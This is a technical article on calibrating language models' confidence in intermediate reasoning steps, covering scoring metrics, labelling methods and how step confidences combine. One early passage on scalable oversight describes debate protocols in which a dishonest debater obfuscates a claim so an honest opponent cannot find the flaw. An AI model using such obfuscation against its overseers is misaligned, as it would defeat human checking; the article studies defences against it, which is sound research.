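# Calibration of Language Model Confidence on Intermediate Reasoning Steps

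## What confidence in an intermediate step means and how it is scored

A language model that solves a problem in steps can give each step a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the step is to be correct. Step-level calibration is how closely these confidences match the proportion of steps that are correct. If a well-calibrated model gives 0.8 to a hundred steps, about eighty of them should be correct. Most research on model confidence covers only final answers. Confidence in intermediate steps is harder to study, partly because a step can be "correct" in several senses.

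*Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a two-hop question, one whose answer rests on two facts: "Which director won an Academy Award first, Quentin Tarantino or Akira Kurosawa?" It splits into two sub-questions, one about when each director first won. The model answers 1994 for Tarantino with confidence 0.9 and 1980 for Kurosawa with confidence 0.3, then concludes with confidence 0.8 that Kurosawa won first. The conclusion is correct, but the date for Kurosawa is wrong, since the dataset gives 1951. Someone who saw only the final confidence of 0.8 would have no hint of this error.

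Such a split forms a tree. Each question is a node, the original question is the root, and the sub-questions that the model answers directly are the leaves. "Step" is the broader term, because many solutions have no tree. A step can be a sub-answer, a line of algebra or an action by an agent.

Where one step ends is partly a matter of choice. In building *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions with errors marked by experts, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that splitting at blank lines gave fragments for some models and long multi-part paragraphs for others, so they had a model redo the paragraph breaks. Step length matters for calibration because a paragraph with five claims has more chances to contain an error than a single line does, so a confidence that suits the line is too high for the paragraph.

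Much of the interest in these numbers comes from scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge. Most existing protocols split a hard task into subtasks, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Iterated amplification, for instance, combines answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard question, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes it. Splitting only helps if people judge the pieces more reliably than the whole, and an overseer rarely has time to judge every piece. The overseer can use node confidence to decide which pieces to check. With the Academy Award question, the overseer would look up Kurosawa's date, ask the model to redo that leaf, or distrust whatever depends on it.

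Some protocols use confidences in intermediate steps as part of their rules. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which one model, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims and another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then uses those probabilities to choose which subclaim they debate next. In earlier recursive debates, a dishonest debater could break an easy question into pieces so hard that an honest opponent could not find the flaw, even knowing that there was one. The estimator does not have to find the flaw. It can give the pieces low probabilities, and the prover must then show that a particular probability is wrong and in which direction. The drawback is that some valid arguments fail because small changes in the subclaims' probabilities would change their conclusion. Step confidences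 also have to be combined, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes is difficult when the uncertainties are correlated. Multiplying the confidences can then give the wrong answer.

### Four ways to get the number

**Token probability.** A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a step gives the probability of that exact wording, which shrinks as the step gets longer, whether or not the step is true. Ishii and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ token probabilities. Four tokens at 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.5 have a product of 0.34 and a geometric mean of 0.76.

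Averaging can hide uncertainty about a single token. In a sentence about an award, most of the uncertainty may be about the year, but a dozen high-probability tokens around it will raise the mean. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2025) addresses this in mathematics by averaging token scores over the mathematical expressions alone. Token probabilities also depend on how an answer is worded. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that "Paris" and "It's Paris" compete for probability although they give the same answer.

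**Verbalized confidence** is a number or phrase that the model states in its output. In one prompt, Ishii and colleagues ask the model for a value from 0.00 to 1.00 after each supporting fact and after the answer. In a variant, the model chooses from thirteen phrases, from "almost certain" to "almost impossible". This method works through any interface that returns text, including commercial ones that hide token probabilities.

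**Self-evaluation.** Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and its own proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The confidence, which they called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". To apply this method to a step, one replaces the proposed answer with the step and includes the work that led up to it. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated in their tests and typically sat near 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration, and showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped on short-answer tasks.

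Sampling agreement has the model solve a problem several times and measures confidence in a step as the share of attempts that contain it. Ishii and colleagues draw ten solutions, pick the set of facts that occurs most often, and score each fact in that set by the fraction of the ten solutions that contain it. Facts in a fixed subject–relation–object format are easy to match, but some matches are still missed. For example, "18+" and the Japanese age rating "CERO D" mean the same thing, and counting them as different lowers the agreement.

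Steps in free-form reasoning are much harder to match across attempts, because two attempts may share none. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, avoid this problem by holding the earlier steps fixed. They sample ten continuations from the point just before a step, and another model judges how many are consistent with the original step. This measures how stable a step is given everything before it, including any mistakes, which is a different quantity from the one Ishii and colleagues compute.

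These signals can give different confidence values for the same reasoning. Gani and colleagues applied three estimators to the same reasoning traces of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on a set of expert-level questions. Mean confidence was 0.70 by sampling agreement, 0.82 by a method that blends token probabilities with the confidence of earlier steps, and 0.61 by DeepConf. DeepConf averages the negative log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. Its scores have no natural upper limit, so the researchers divided them by 8 and capped the result at 1. A score of 0.8 on such a scale does not necessarily mean "right 80% of the time". A finding that a model is overconfident about its steps therefore depends on the signal used as well as the model.

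### Calibration, discrimination and a worked example

A confidence $c$ is calibrated if, among all the steps where $c = p$, a fraction $p$ are right. In practice researchers sort steps into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's mean confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b\bigr|$$

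where group $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ steps. Suppose a model produces twenty steps and gives each one a confidence of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3.

| Confidence | Steps | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| All | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | | **0.090** |

The ECE is 0.09. The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is 0.69 − 0.60 = +0.09, so the model is overconfident overall. The two figures are equal only because the model is overconfident in every group. If it were underconfident in one group, that group's gap would partly cancel the others in the signed figure but add to the ECE.

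A rule that assigns 0.6 confidence to every step would have an ECE of zero, because all twenty steps would fall into one group with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6. By this measure the rule beats the model, but it doesn't help an overseer decide which steps to check. An overseer with time for four checks could use the model's numbers to pick the four steps at 0.3 and would find three of the eight errors. Four random checks would find 1.6 on average. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) warns that group-based measures can reward a predictor that has collapsed to a single value.

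The constant rule lacks discrimination, which is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right step has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model above scores 0.74, while the constant rule scores 0.5, which is chance. AUROC does not measure calibration, since halving every confidence leaves the ranking unchanged.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and how informative the confidence is. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and lower is better. The model scores 0.201 and the constant rule 0.240, so the model does better here despite its miscalibration because its confidence is more informative. Always giving a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is usually above zero even under perfect calibration. It also depends on how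 hard the steps were, which makes it awkward to compare across datasets.

ECE also depends on how predictions are grouped. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, while Ishii and colleagues used ten groups covering equal ranges of confidence. Lin and colleagues caution that this choice, like the number of groups, can change which method scores better. A small difference in ECE between two papers is therefore very weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

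### What "right" can mean for a step

All these formulas need to know whether a step was right, and there are at least three things a researcher might check.

*Local correctness* means that the step is right given its inputs. *Prefix correctness* means that the step and everything before it are right. *Success probability* is the chance that continuing the solution from this point leads to a correct final answer. Park and colleagues define it for a particular model that continues the solution, so it depends on both the step and the model.

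Local correctness and success probability differ for the Kurosawa date. The year 1980 is wrong, so a confidence of 0.3 looks sensible as an estimate of local correctness. But 1980 still comes before 1994, so a model that continues from this step will very probably name the right director, and 0.3 is far too low as an estimate of success probability.

All three differ in this longer example. The problem is to find $x^2 + 1$ given that $4x = 12$, and the success probabilities are invented for illustration.

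| Step | Local correctness | Prefix correctness | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. $4x = 12$, so $x = 2$ | wrong | wrong | 0.40 |
| 2. So $x^2 = 4$ | right | wrong | 0.30 |
| 3. Check: $4 \times 2 = 8$, not 12. So $x = 3$ | right | wrong | 0.95 |
| 4. $x^2 + 1 = 10$ | right | wrong | 1.00 |

Suppose the model gives step 2 a confidence of 0.95. That is very good if scored against local correctness, but badly overconfident if scored against prefix correctness or success probability. Two studies could take identical numbers from the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. If confidence is instead measured by resampling with the earlier steps held fixed, step 2 will probably show high agreement, because almost any continuation from $x = 2$ will square it correctly. Resampling agreement of this kind is therefore better suited to local correctness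 than to the other two targets.

Zheng and colleagues use a nearly identical case, in which $x$ is 2 but should be 3, to argue that the correctness of steps after the first error is ambiguous. Their benchmark therefore marks only the earliest error in each solution. This works for solutions that never recover, but less well for those from newer reasoning models, which often backtrack to correct a mistake. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) label a step in those traces wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a fresh, sound approach. By these rules, step 2 is wrong and steps 3 and 4 are right, which matches none of the columns in the table.

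Lin and colleagues also discuss a "survival" label for agents, which counts a step as right if a successful continuation still exists. Multiplying the survival labels across a run gives the success of the whole run, which is generally not true of local labels. But nobody can observe survival labels while the agent is working.

Zheng and colleagues had experts read solutions whose final answers were correct and counted those with an error somewhere in the reasoning. The share was 3.5% on grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% on competition problems (MATH), and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of Olympiad-level problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). The solutions came from open models of 2024, and stronger models may well do better on the same problems. Still, a correct final answer was weaker evidence of correct steps on harder problems, which is a concern for any study that scores step confidence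 against the final answer.

Many studies score confidence in a step by whether the final answer is correct. For example, *Mind the Generation Process* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the confidence of a partial solution as the probability that the model will end up with the correct output. This is a reasonable measure, particularly for deciding whether to abandon an attempt early, but it does not identify which line an overseer should check.

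### Where step labels come from

**Gold evidence.** Some question-answering datasets list the facts that support each answer, so researchers can check the model's sub-answers against them. The dataset behind the Academy Award question lists an average of 2.2 facts per question. Ishii and colleagues had GPT-4.1 do the matching, and its judgments matched a human checker's 93% to 95% of the time, depending on which model had produced the facts being checked. They point out that the errors affect all confidence methods alike, which protects comparisons between methods but not the absolute numbers. If a judge wrongly rejects 6% of true facts, a model that is always right and always gives a confidence of 1.0 will have an ECE of 0.06. A true fact can also count as wrong because it is missing from the list, and some listed facts are questionable. For example, the listed year for Tarantino is 1994,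 although the ceremony took place in 1995.

Human annotators can label steps in any kind of solution, but they are expensive and often disagree. ProcessBench used annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise who could see reference solutions. Three of them labeled each solution, and up to two more were added if they disagreed. About 30% of solutions were discarded because no three annotators reached the same verdict. Among the solutions that were kept, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions that contained an error. The remaining labels are probably good, but they favor steps whose correctness is easy to settle, and those may also be the steps on which a model's confidence is easiest to calibrate.

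A strong model can read a solution and mark each step far more cheaply than human annotators can, but it typically seems to be too lenient. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained step-scoring models on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench. On the MATH problems, the model trained on a judge's labels passed 94.8% of the flawless solutions but located only 33.5% of the errors. The model trained on human labels passed 90.1% and located 48.0%, with less than a third as much training data. The comparison somewhat favors the model trained on human labels, because the test labels also came from humans who were looking for the earliest error.

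A rollout is a continuation sampled from a partial solution. Researchers have a model finish the problem several times from a given step and count how often the final answer is correct. This method needs only the answer key, so it scales well, and many training sets for step-scoring models use it. *SCAN* (2025) follows the common convention of calling a step correct if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer.

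Labeling a step correct when at least one rollout succeeds is an unreliable test of local correctness, because it can mislabel both wrong and correct steps. If a step is wrong but the model completing the solution repairs the error one time in five, the chance of at least one success in eight rollouts, the number used by both Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, is $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. The wrong step will therefore usually be labeled "correct". *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes this kind of false positive. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that only one completion in twenty succeeds, all eight rollouts fail with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%, and the step is labeled "wrong".

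Sampling more rollouts does not solve this problem. With sixteen rollouts, more of the correct steps would be labeled correct, but the false-positive rate in the first case would rise to 97%. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) likewise reports that rollout labels deviated significantly from human labels regardless of the sampling budget or the model's capability. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which rollouts and a model judge agreed on the location of the error, which left about 40% of their data.

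Rollouts, on the other hand, are the natural way to measure success probability, provided the researcher keeps the fraction of successes instead of rounding it to right or wrong. The estimate still has sampling noise, which is considerable with few rollouts. With eight, the standard error is about 0.18 when the true probability is 0.5. The result also depends on which model completes the solutions. Yang and colleagues had two different models complete the same 1,000 solutions, and the resulting right-or-wrong labels matched on only 79% of steps, with less agreement on longer solutions. Many of these labels must be wrong if they are meant to show local correctness. The disagreement may not be an error if they are meant to reflect success probability, because the two models may have different chances of solving the problem. A study of one model's confidence should therefore use rollouts from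 that model.

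## Theory: what step confidence implies about the final answer

Someone who receives an answer broken into steps usually wants a single confidence for the final answer. Computing it from the step confidences requires an aggregation rule, and every such rule depends on assumptions about how the steps relate. In the simplest case, the final answer is correct exactly when every step is locally correct.

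### The chain rule

The chance that two steps are both right is the chance that step 1 is right, times the chance that step 2 is right given that step 1 was. Applying this repeatedly to a solution of $T$ steps gives

$$R = \prod_{k=1}^{T} q_k, \qquad q_k = \Pr(\text{step } k \text{ right} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,k-1 \text{ all right})$$

where $R$ is the chance that all the steps are right. This is exact, and it doesn't require the steps to be independent. The catch is that $q_k$ covers only the solutions that are still free of errors when they reach step $k$. The average accuracy of the step, $p_k$, covers all solutions, including those where something had already gone wrong.

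The product of the steps' average accuracies can differ a lot from the chance that every step is right. Suppose step 1 is right 80% of the time, and step 2 is right 90% of the time after a right step 1 but only 40% of the time after a wrong one. The average accuracy of step 2 is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Multiplying the averages gives 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, but the chance that both steps are right is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

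Multiplying reported confidences is valid if each one equals $q_k$, the probability that step $k$ is correct given that all earlier steps are correct. Self-evaluation prompts that show a model its earlier work don't necessarily elicit this probability. A model with low confidence in step 2 may lower its confidence in step 4 for that reason, and the product then counts the same possible error twice. Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee that the confidences equal $q_k$ either, because an ECE computed over all steps includes steps that follow an error.

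The confidences also have to rest on the same evidence. If a program crashes at step 6 because of a mistake in step 2, the model's original confidence of 0.95 in step 2 is out of date and should be revised before it goes into the product.

Finally, the steps must cover everything the root depends on. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) splits the claim that an agent completed its task into subclaims that are each necessary and together sufficient. The paper proves that if every split has this property, the root is right exactly when all the leaves are, however deep the tree is. A language model does the splitting, so the property holds only approximately in practice, and a subclaim is easy to leave out. For example, the Academy Award question has two leaves, one date for each director, but the model must also compare the dates correctly, and that comparison needs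 its own confidence.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, use the chain rule to analyze a system that checks each step, retries after a rejection, and keeps the first result that passes. Their analysis allows later steps to depend on earlier ones in any way. Under their formula, the system can guarantee 95% reliability over 100 steps only if fewer than about 0.05% of accepted steps are wrong, however many retries it allows. This threshold assumes the worst case, in which no later step repairs an error.

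### Calibrated steps can have a miscalibrated product

Lin and colleagues use a coin flip to show that perfectly calibrated step confidences don't determine how often an agent succeeds. The agent takes two steps and succeeds only if both are right. In the first case, both steps are right if a fair coin lands heads and wrong if it lands tails. Each step is right half the time, so a constant confidence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated. The product of the two confidences is 1/4, but the agent succeeds half the time. If instead step 1 is right only on heads and step 2 only on tails, the confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the agent never succeeds.

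The chain rule gives the correct probability that both steps are right for each agent. For one agent, step 2 is certain to be right if step 1 is, so the probability is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. For the other, step 2 is certain to be wrong if step 1 is right, so the probability is 1/2 × 0 = 0. The constant confidence is an average accuracy, and it doesn't distinguish between the two agents.

For two steps, the correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes fills in the missing information:

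$$\Pr(\text{both right}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_k = \sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of step $k$'s outcome, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With both accuracies at 0.80, the formula gives 0.64 + 0.16$\rho$. The example with 90% and 40% has a correlation of 0.5, which gives 0.72 as before.

With more than two steps, pairwise correlations no longer determine the chance that every step is right. Given only the steps' average accuracies $p_k$, that chance can lie anywhere between $\max(0, \sum p_k - (T-1))$ and the smallest $p_k$, where $T$ is the number of steps. The lower limit applies when no two errors occur in the same solution, and the upper limit when the weakest step fails whenever any other step does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that if each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the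 chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps. Without the assumption of independence, that chance could be anything from 0.31 to 0.99.

Lin and colleagues narrow this with a bound that uses the correlation $\rho_k$ between step $k$ being right and *all* the earlier steps being right:

$$\Bigl|R - \prod_k p_k\Bigr| \le \sum_{k=2}^{T} |q_k - p_k|, \qquad q_k - p_k = \rho_k\,\sigma_k\sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1}$$

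Here $R_{k-1}$ is the probability that the first $k-1$ steps are all correct. The last factor grows as error-free solutions become rarer, so even a weak correlation matters late in a long run. If each step has an accuracy of 0.9, a constant correlation of 0.1 gives a bound of about 0.06 for five steps, which is tight enough to be useful. For twenty steps at the same accuracy, the bound exceeds 1 once the correlation reaches about 0.13, which makes it uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Estimating the correlations also requires labeled runs that are still error-free at step $k$, and these become rarer as $k$ grows.

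The results above concern the product of average accuracies, but reported confidences vary from problem to problem, which can make their product more accurate. Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are hard, and that both steps of a solution are right with probability 0.9 each on easy problems and 0.5 each on hard ones, independently within each problem. The average accuracy of each step is 0.7, and the product of the averages is 0.49, but the true chance that both steps are right is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. A model that reports 0.9 on easy problems and 0.5 on hard ones has products of 0.81 and 0.25, which are exactly right because its confidences account for difficulty, the only source of dependence between the steps. A model that reports 0.7 on every step is also calibrated, but its product of 0.49 is wrong for both kinds of problem.

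### Which way dependence pushes

Errors in multi-step work tend to come together, since later steps build on earlier ones. That is positive dependence, and for given average accuracies it makes the product too *low*. This is perhaps the most useful point in the analysis by Lin and colleagues, because many people expect the opposite. They split the error of the root confidence into two parts:

$$\prod c_k - R = \Bigl(\prod c_k - \prod p_k\Bigr) - \Bigl(R - \prod p_k\Bigr)$$

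The first bracket compares the reported confidences $c_k$ with the average accuracies. The second is the effect of dependence. When dependence is positive, subtracting it lowers the root confidence relative to the truth. If the product of a model's step confidences is far too high, positive dependence can't be the reason, and the reported confidences need checking. On one set of chained questions, the first bracket was estimated at about +0.47 and the second at +0.05.

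Two other papers reach the opposite conclusion. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats independence as an upper bound on success because an error makes the next step harder. But if a single error ruins the solution, the added difficulty of the next step doesn't affect the chance of success. Suppose step 1 is right 80% of the time, and step 2 is right 80% of the time after a right step 1 but 40% after a wrong one. The chance that both are right is 0.64, with or without the drop to 40%. The drop only lowers step 2's average accuracy, from 0.80 to 0.72.

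*Beyond pass@1* (2026) goes further and states that correlated step failures make long tasks exponentially worse than independent ones. If $\epsilon$ is the average failure rate of a step, this is impossible, because the chance of at least one failure in $T$ steps can't exceed $T\epsilon$. For twenty steps with a 1% failure rate, that chance is 0.18 if failures are independent and at most 0.20 if they are correlated. The paper did find that reliability fell faster with task length than it would if steps were independent and equally hard. A more plausible explanation than correlation is that $q_k$ declines over a long task, for instance because later steps are harder.

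The coin example depends on how one labels a step. Lin and colleagues point out that the agent that never succeeds is no longer a counterexample under survival labels, which mark a step by whether success is still possible after it. The agent's first step always makes success impossible, so the label is always "wrong" and a confidence of 1/2 is no longer calibrated. They conclude that survival labels remove the problem.

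That conclusion seems too strong, because the agent whose steps are both right on heads is still a counterexample under survival labels. Each step survives half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 in each is calibrated. The product is 1/4, but the agent succeeds half the time. Survival labels always multiply to the outcome, but their probabilities still multiply only in the conditional form. The last step's survival label is the outcome, so a calibrated confidence in that step is also calibrated for the outcome, without any multiplication.

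### How a bias in each step compounds

Suppose a root needs five leaves to be correct, and a model gives each leaf a confidence of 0.95. Given correct inputs, each leaf is right only 80% of the time. The product of the stated confidences is $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, while the true chance that all five are right is $0.80^5 \approx 0.33$. The model is therefore overconfident by 0.15 on each leaf and by about 0.45 at the root.

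| Leaves | Stated root confidence | True chance | Gap | Stated ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 31 |

The gap peaks at nine leaves and then shrinks, because both numbers are heading for zero. The ratio keeps growing. Taking logarithms gives the general form:

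$$\ln \frac{\prod c_k}{R} = \sum_{k} \ln \frac{c_k}{q_k}$$

Each leaf adds its log ratio to the error of the root. The five leaves above contribute $\ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.17$ each, and the total of 0.86 corresponds to the factor of 2.4.

Very small biases matter in long chains. If a model assigns 0.99 confidence to steps that are right 97% of the time, its step-level ECE is 0.02, which would look excellent in most papers. Over thirty steps, the product of its confidences is 0.74, but the true chance that every step is right is 0.40. Step-level ECE is therefore a poor guide to whether the product is usable, at least when the number of steps is unknown.

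An underconfident model makes the root's confidence too low. If it gives 0.80 to each of five leaves that are right 95% of the time, the root gets 0.33 when its true chance of being right is 0.77, and an overseer will throw away many good answers. Biases of opposite sign cancel. If two leaves are each right 80% of the time and the model gives one 0.67 and the other 0.95, the root comes out about right even though both leaf confidences are badly off.

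Dependence between steps can also hide a bias. In the example where two steps are each right 80% of the time and both are right 72% of the time, a model that gives each step a confidence of 0.85 is overconfident on both, but the product is about 0.72, which is calibrated for the final answer.

It is hard to infer step calibration from final answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, had no labels for individual claims, so they trained claim confidences using only the correctness of the final result. They consider taking either the product or the minimum of the claim confidences as the confidence in the final result, and note that ten steps at 80% multiply to only 11%. Suppose a model's ten-step solutions are right 80% of the time. The final confidence is calibrated if each step gets 0.978 under the product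 rule, or 0.80 under the minimum rule. The final answers fit both sets of step confidences equally well, so they can't show which set is correct.

### Product, minimum, mean and "at least one"

The table applies several rules to the five leaves, first with the stated confidences and then with the true chances. The next column has four leaves at 0.95 and one at 0.50. The "union bound" row is the lower limit of the earlier range.

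| Rule | Five at 0.95 | Five at 0.80 | Four at 0.95, one at 0.50 | When the result is the root's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.41 | The root needs every leaf, and the leaves are independent |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | The root needs every leaf, and the weakest fails whenever any other does |
| Union bound | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.30 | The root needs every leaf, and no two leaves fail together |
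| Mean | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.86 | The root depends on one leaf picked at random |
| At least one succeeds | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 | Any leaf is enough, and the leaves are independent |

If the root is correct only when all five leaves are correct, and the leaves are independent, the true probability that the root is correct is 0.33. When the leaf confidences are too high, their product overestimates this probability by 0.45, and their minimum and mean each overestimate it by 0.62.

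The mean is hard to justify for a root that needs every leaf, since four strong leaves can keep it high despite a weak one. It also depends on the shape of the tree. If the leaf at 0.50 sits directly under the root and the other four sit under one sibling node, averaging level by level gives 0.73 instead of 0.86. King and colleagues note that the product is the same for every shape.

A weakness of the product is that it depends on how finely the model splits the problem. Splitting a leaf in two should leave the root confidence unchanged, because each new leaf should get a higher confidence than the original. But if a model gives every leaf about 0.95, its root confidence in the same answer to the same problem drops from about 0.77 with five leaves to about 0.60 with ten. Two leaves that state the same fact in different words also make the root confidence too low, because the product counts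 their shared uncertainty twice.

King and colleagues compared the rules on identical trees, scoring the root confidence against whether the agent completed its task. On 192 runs of enterprise software tasks, ECE was 0.13 for the product, 0.22 for the union bound, 0.28 for the minimum and 0.51 for the mean. The order was the same on 187 coding runs, where ECE was 0.11, 0.14, 0.20 and 0.25. The minimum discriminated a little better than the product on the enterprise tasks, though (AUROC 0.72 against 0.67).

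The result counts against the mean. They also take it as support for the product and its independence assumption, but rules that produce lower numbers will do better whenever the leaves are overconfident, whatever the dependence between them. Scores against task outcomes can't separate these explanations. The union bound also did well, though its assumption about dependence is quite different, which suggests that low numbers explain at least part of the product's success.

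The "at least one succeeds" rule applies to a different kind of tree, in which the leaves are alternative attempts at the same question. Its formula is $1 - \prod(1 - c_k)$, and positive correlation now lowers the true probability instead of raising it. If two attempts are each right 80% of the time, the probability that at least one is right is 0.96 if they are independent, 0.88 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.80 if they always fail together. Attempts by one model at one question probably share many misunderstandings, so this rule will tend to be too optimistic even with perfectly calibrated leaves. It also gives the chance that at least one attempt is right, which is useful only to someone who can recognize the right answer.

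Retrying each leaf separately combines the two kinds of tree. If each leaf in the five-leaf problem is right 80% of the time, at least one of two complete attempts is fully correct 55% of the time. Two attempts at each leaf include a right answer for every leaf 82% of the time, because the right answers no longer have to occur in the same attempt. Liu and colleagues prove the general inequality behind this for two subproblems.

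Correctly multiplying confidences can also *raise* the result when several programs answer the same question. *Combining Independent Modules to Solve Multiple-choice Synonym and Analogy Problems* (Turney, Bigham and colleagues) multiplies the probabilities that the programs give to each option, corrects for how likely the option was beforehand, and rescales so that the options add up to 1. If two independent, calibrated programs each give 0.8 to the same one of two equally likely options, the result is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. For two necessary steps, multiplying the same numbers gives 0.64. The paper's rule would also give 0.94 for two copies of one program, although the copy adds no evidence, so the method includes weights that can switch off a redundant program.

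### Choosing the most confident branch

Many systems produce several candidate solutions and keep the one with the highest confidence. Suppose a model can also answer the five-leaf question directly, and correctly rates that answer at 0.70. The decomposed answer has a stated confidence of 0.77, so the system picks it, and the system's chance of being right falls from 0.70 to 0.33.

If the model assigns each leaf a confidence of 0.95, the decomposed answer beats a direct answer at 0.70 for any tree of up to six leaves. At the true chance of 0.80 per leaf, it should win only if there is a single leaf. The direct answer can lose even if the model inflates its confidence by the same factor as each leaf's. A direct answer that is right 60% of the time would then get a confidence of 0.71, which is still below the 0.77 for a decomposed answer with five leaves. When every step has the same bias,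 branches with more steps accumulate more of it.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzes how picking the option with the highest estimated value leads to overestimation, even when the individual estimates are unbiased. In an example from the paper, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. The effect shrinks as the true values move further apart, and this result still held after Smith and Winkler corrected the paper's simulation figures in 2007.

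Searching more branches makes the winning branch's confidence less trustworthy. If each solution has a true chance of 0.70 of being correct, and its confidence is typically off by about 0.10 in either direction, the most confident of three solutions will have an average confidence of 0.78. With sixteen branches, that average rises to 0.88.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found a large effect of this kind when models rewrote their own instructions and kept the version that scored best on a small test. With 16 test items, the best rewrite's lead over the average one fell on fresh items to between 1% and 51% of its size on the test. They correct for this by shrinking each estimate toward the average. If the true values have variance $s^2$ and the errors have variance $e^2$, each candidate's lead is multiplied by $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$. With both standard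 deviations at 0.10, an estimate of 0.85 for one branch, among branches that average 0.70, shrinks to 0.775. An error shared by all the candidates doesn't change which one wins, but it remains in the winner's score.

Calibration protects against this, but it must hold for each kind of branch. If every branch's confidence is calibrated and the branches are unrelated, the winner's confidence is also calibrated, since a calibrated confidence already includes the shrinkage. But a model can be calibrated over all its answers pooled together because its underconfidence in direct answers offsets its overconfidence in decomposed ones. These errors no longer cancel when the choice is between a direct and a decomposed answer.

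One response is to stop relying on absolute scores. In the tree search described in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), self-evaluation tends to give mediocre steps high scores, so the system estimates how much the latest action improved on the state before it and adds that change to the previous score. This should remove an error that affects a step and its predecessor equally, but if the model overrates every improvement, the errors still add up along the branch.

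### When a wrong step does not sink the answer

The answer to the Academy Award question was right even though the date for Kurosawa was wrong. For problems like this, the chance that all steps are right is only part of the chance that the root is right:

$$\Pr(\text{root right}) = R + (1-R)\,g$$

where $g$ is the chance that a solution with at least one wrong step still reaches the right answer. In the five-leaf example $R$ is 0.33, and a $g$ of 0.3 raises the root's chance to 0.53. If $g$ were 0.66, the root would be right 77% of the time. The stated confidence of 0.77 would then be perfectly calibrated, with every leaf still overconfident by 0.15. Good calibration at the root is therefore weak evidence about the leaves in any domain where errors are often harmless.

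Successful runs often still contain an uncorrected error, at least in some domains. *SecondChance* (2026) tests whether agents recover from errors already present in a run. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, 40 of the 84 continuations that completed the task left the original error in place.

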